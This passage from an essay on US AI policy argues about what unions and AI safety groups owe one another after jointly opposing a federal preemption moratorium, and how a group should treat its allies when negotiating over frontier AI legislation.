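Unions fought the moratorium because it threatened their own laws, and they would have fought it even if AI safety advocates had never existed. Safety groups also fought it to protect their own laws. Each camp benefited from the other's work, but neither gave anything up to help the other. Their shared opposition to preemption therefore doesn't give SEIU a reasonable claim to Encode's endorsement of the next hiring bill. SEIU has a better claim from having supported SB 53, which did little for its members.

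A shared defence does create a narrower duty not to trade away the allies' laws for a concession they helped to win. Sponsors offered serious frontier rules only after preemption with nothing in return had failed twice. Unions, parents and civil rights groups had helped to defeat it, so they had helped push the sponsors to offer more. But Bullock traces a change of mood in Washington to Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April 2026, and alarm about cyberattacks might have produced the same offer without any alliance. That possibility weakens the allies' claim but doesn't remove it, because without their resistance Congress might have passed the moratorium before Mythos appeared.

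The duty doesn't require a safety group to refuse every bill its allies dislike. If a union opposed the FRONTIER Act because it wanted job protections added, the group could still support the act, since it leaves the union's existing state laws in place. The duty also doesn't last forever. A group that thinks it might one day accept preemption of hiring laws in return for strong frontier rules can say so before the next fight, and its allies can decide how much to rely on it. A group that has signed a letter asking for a floor should tell the other signatories before it negotiates for anything less, so that they have time to oppose the deal or ask for their own laws to be exempt.
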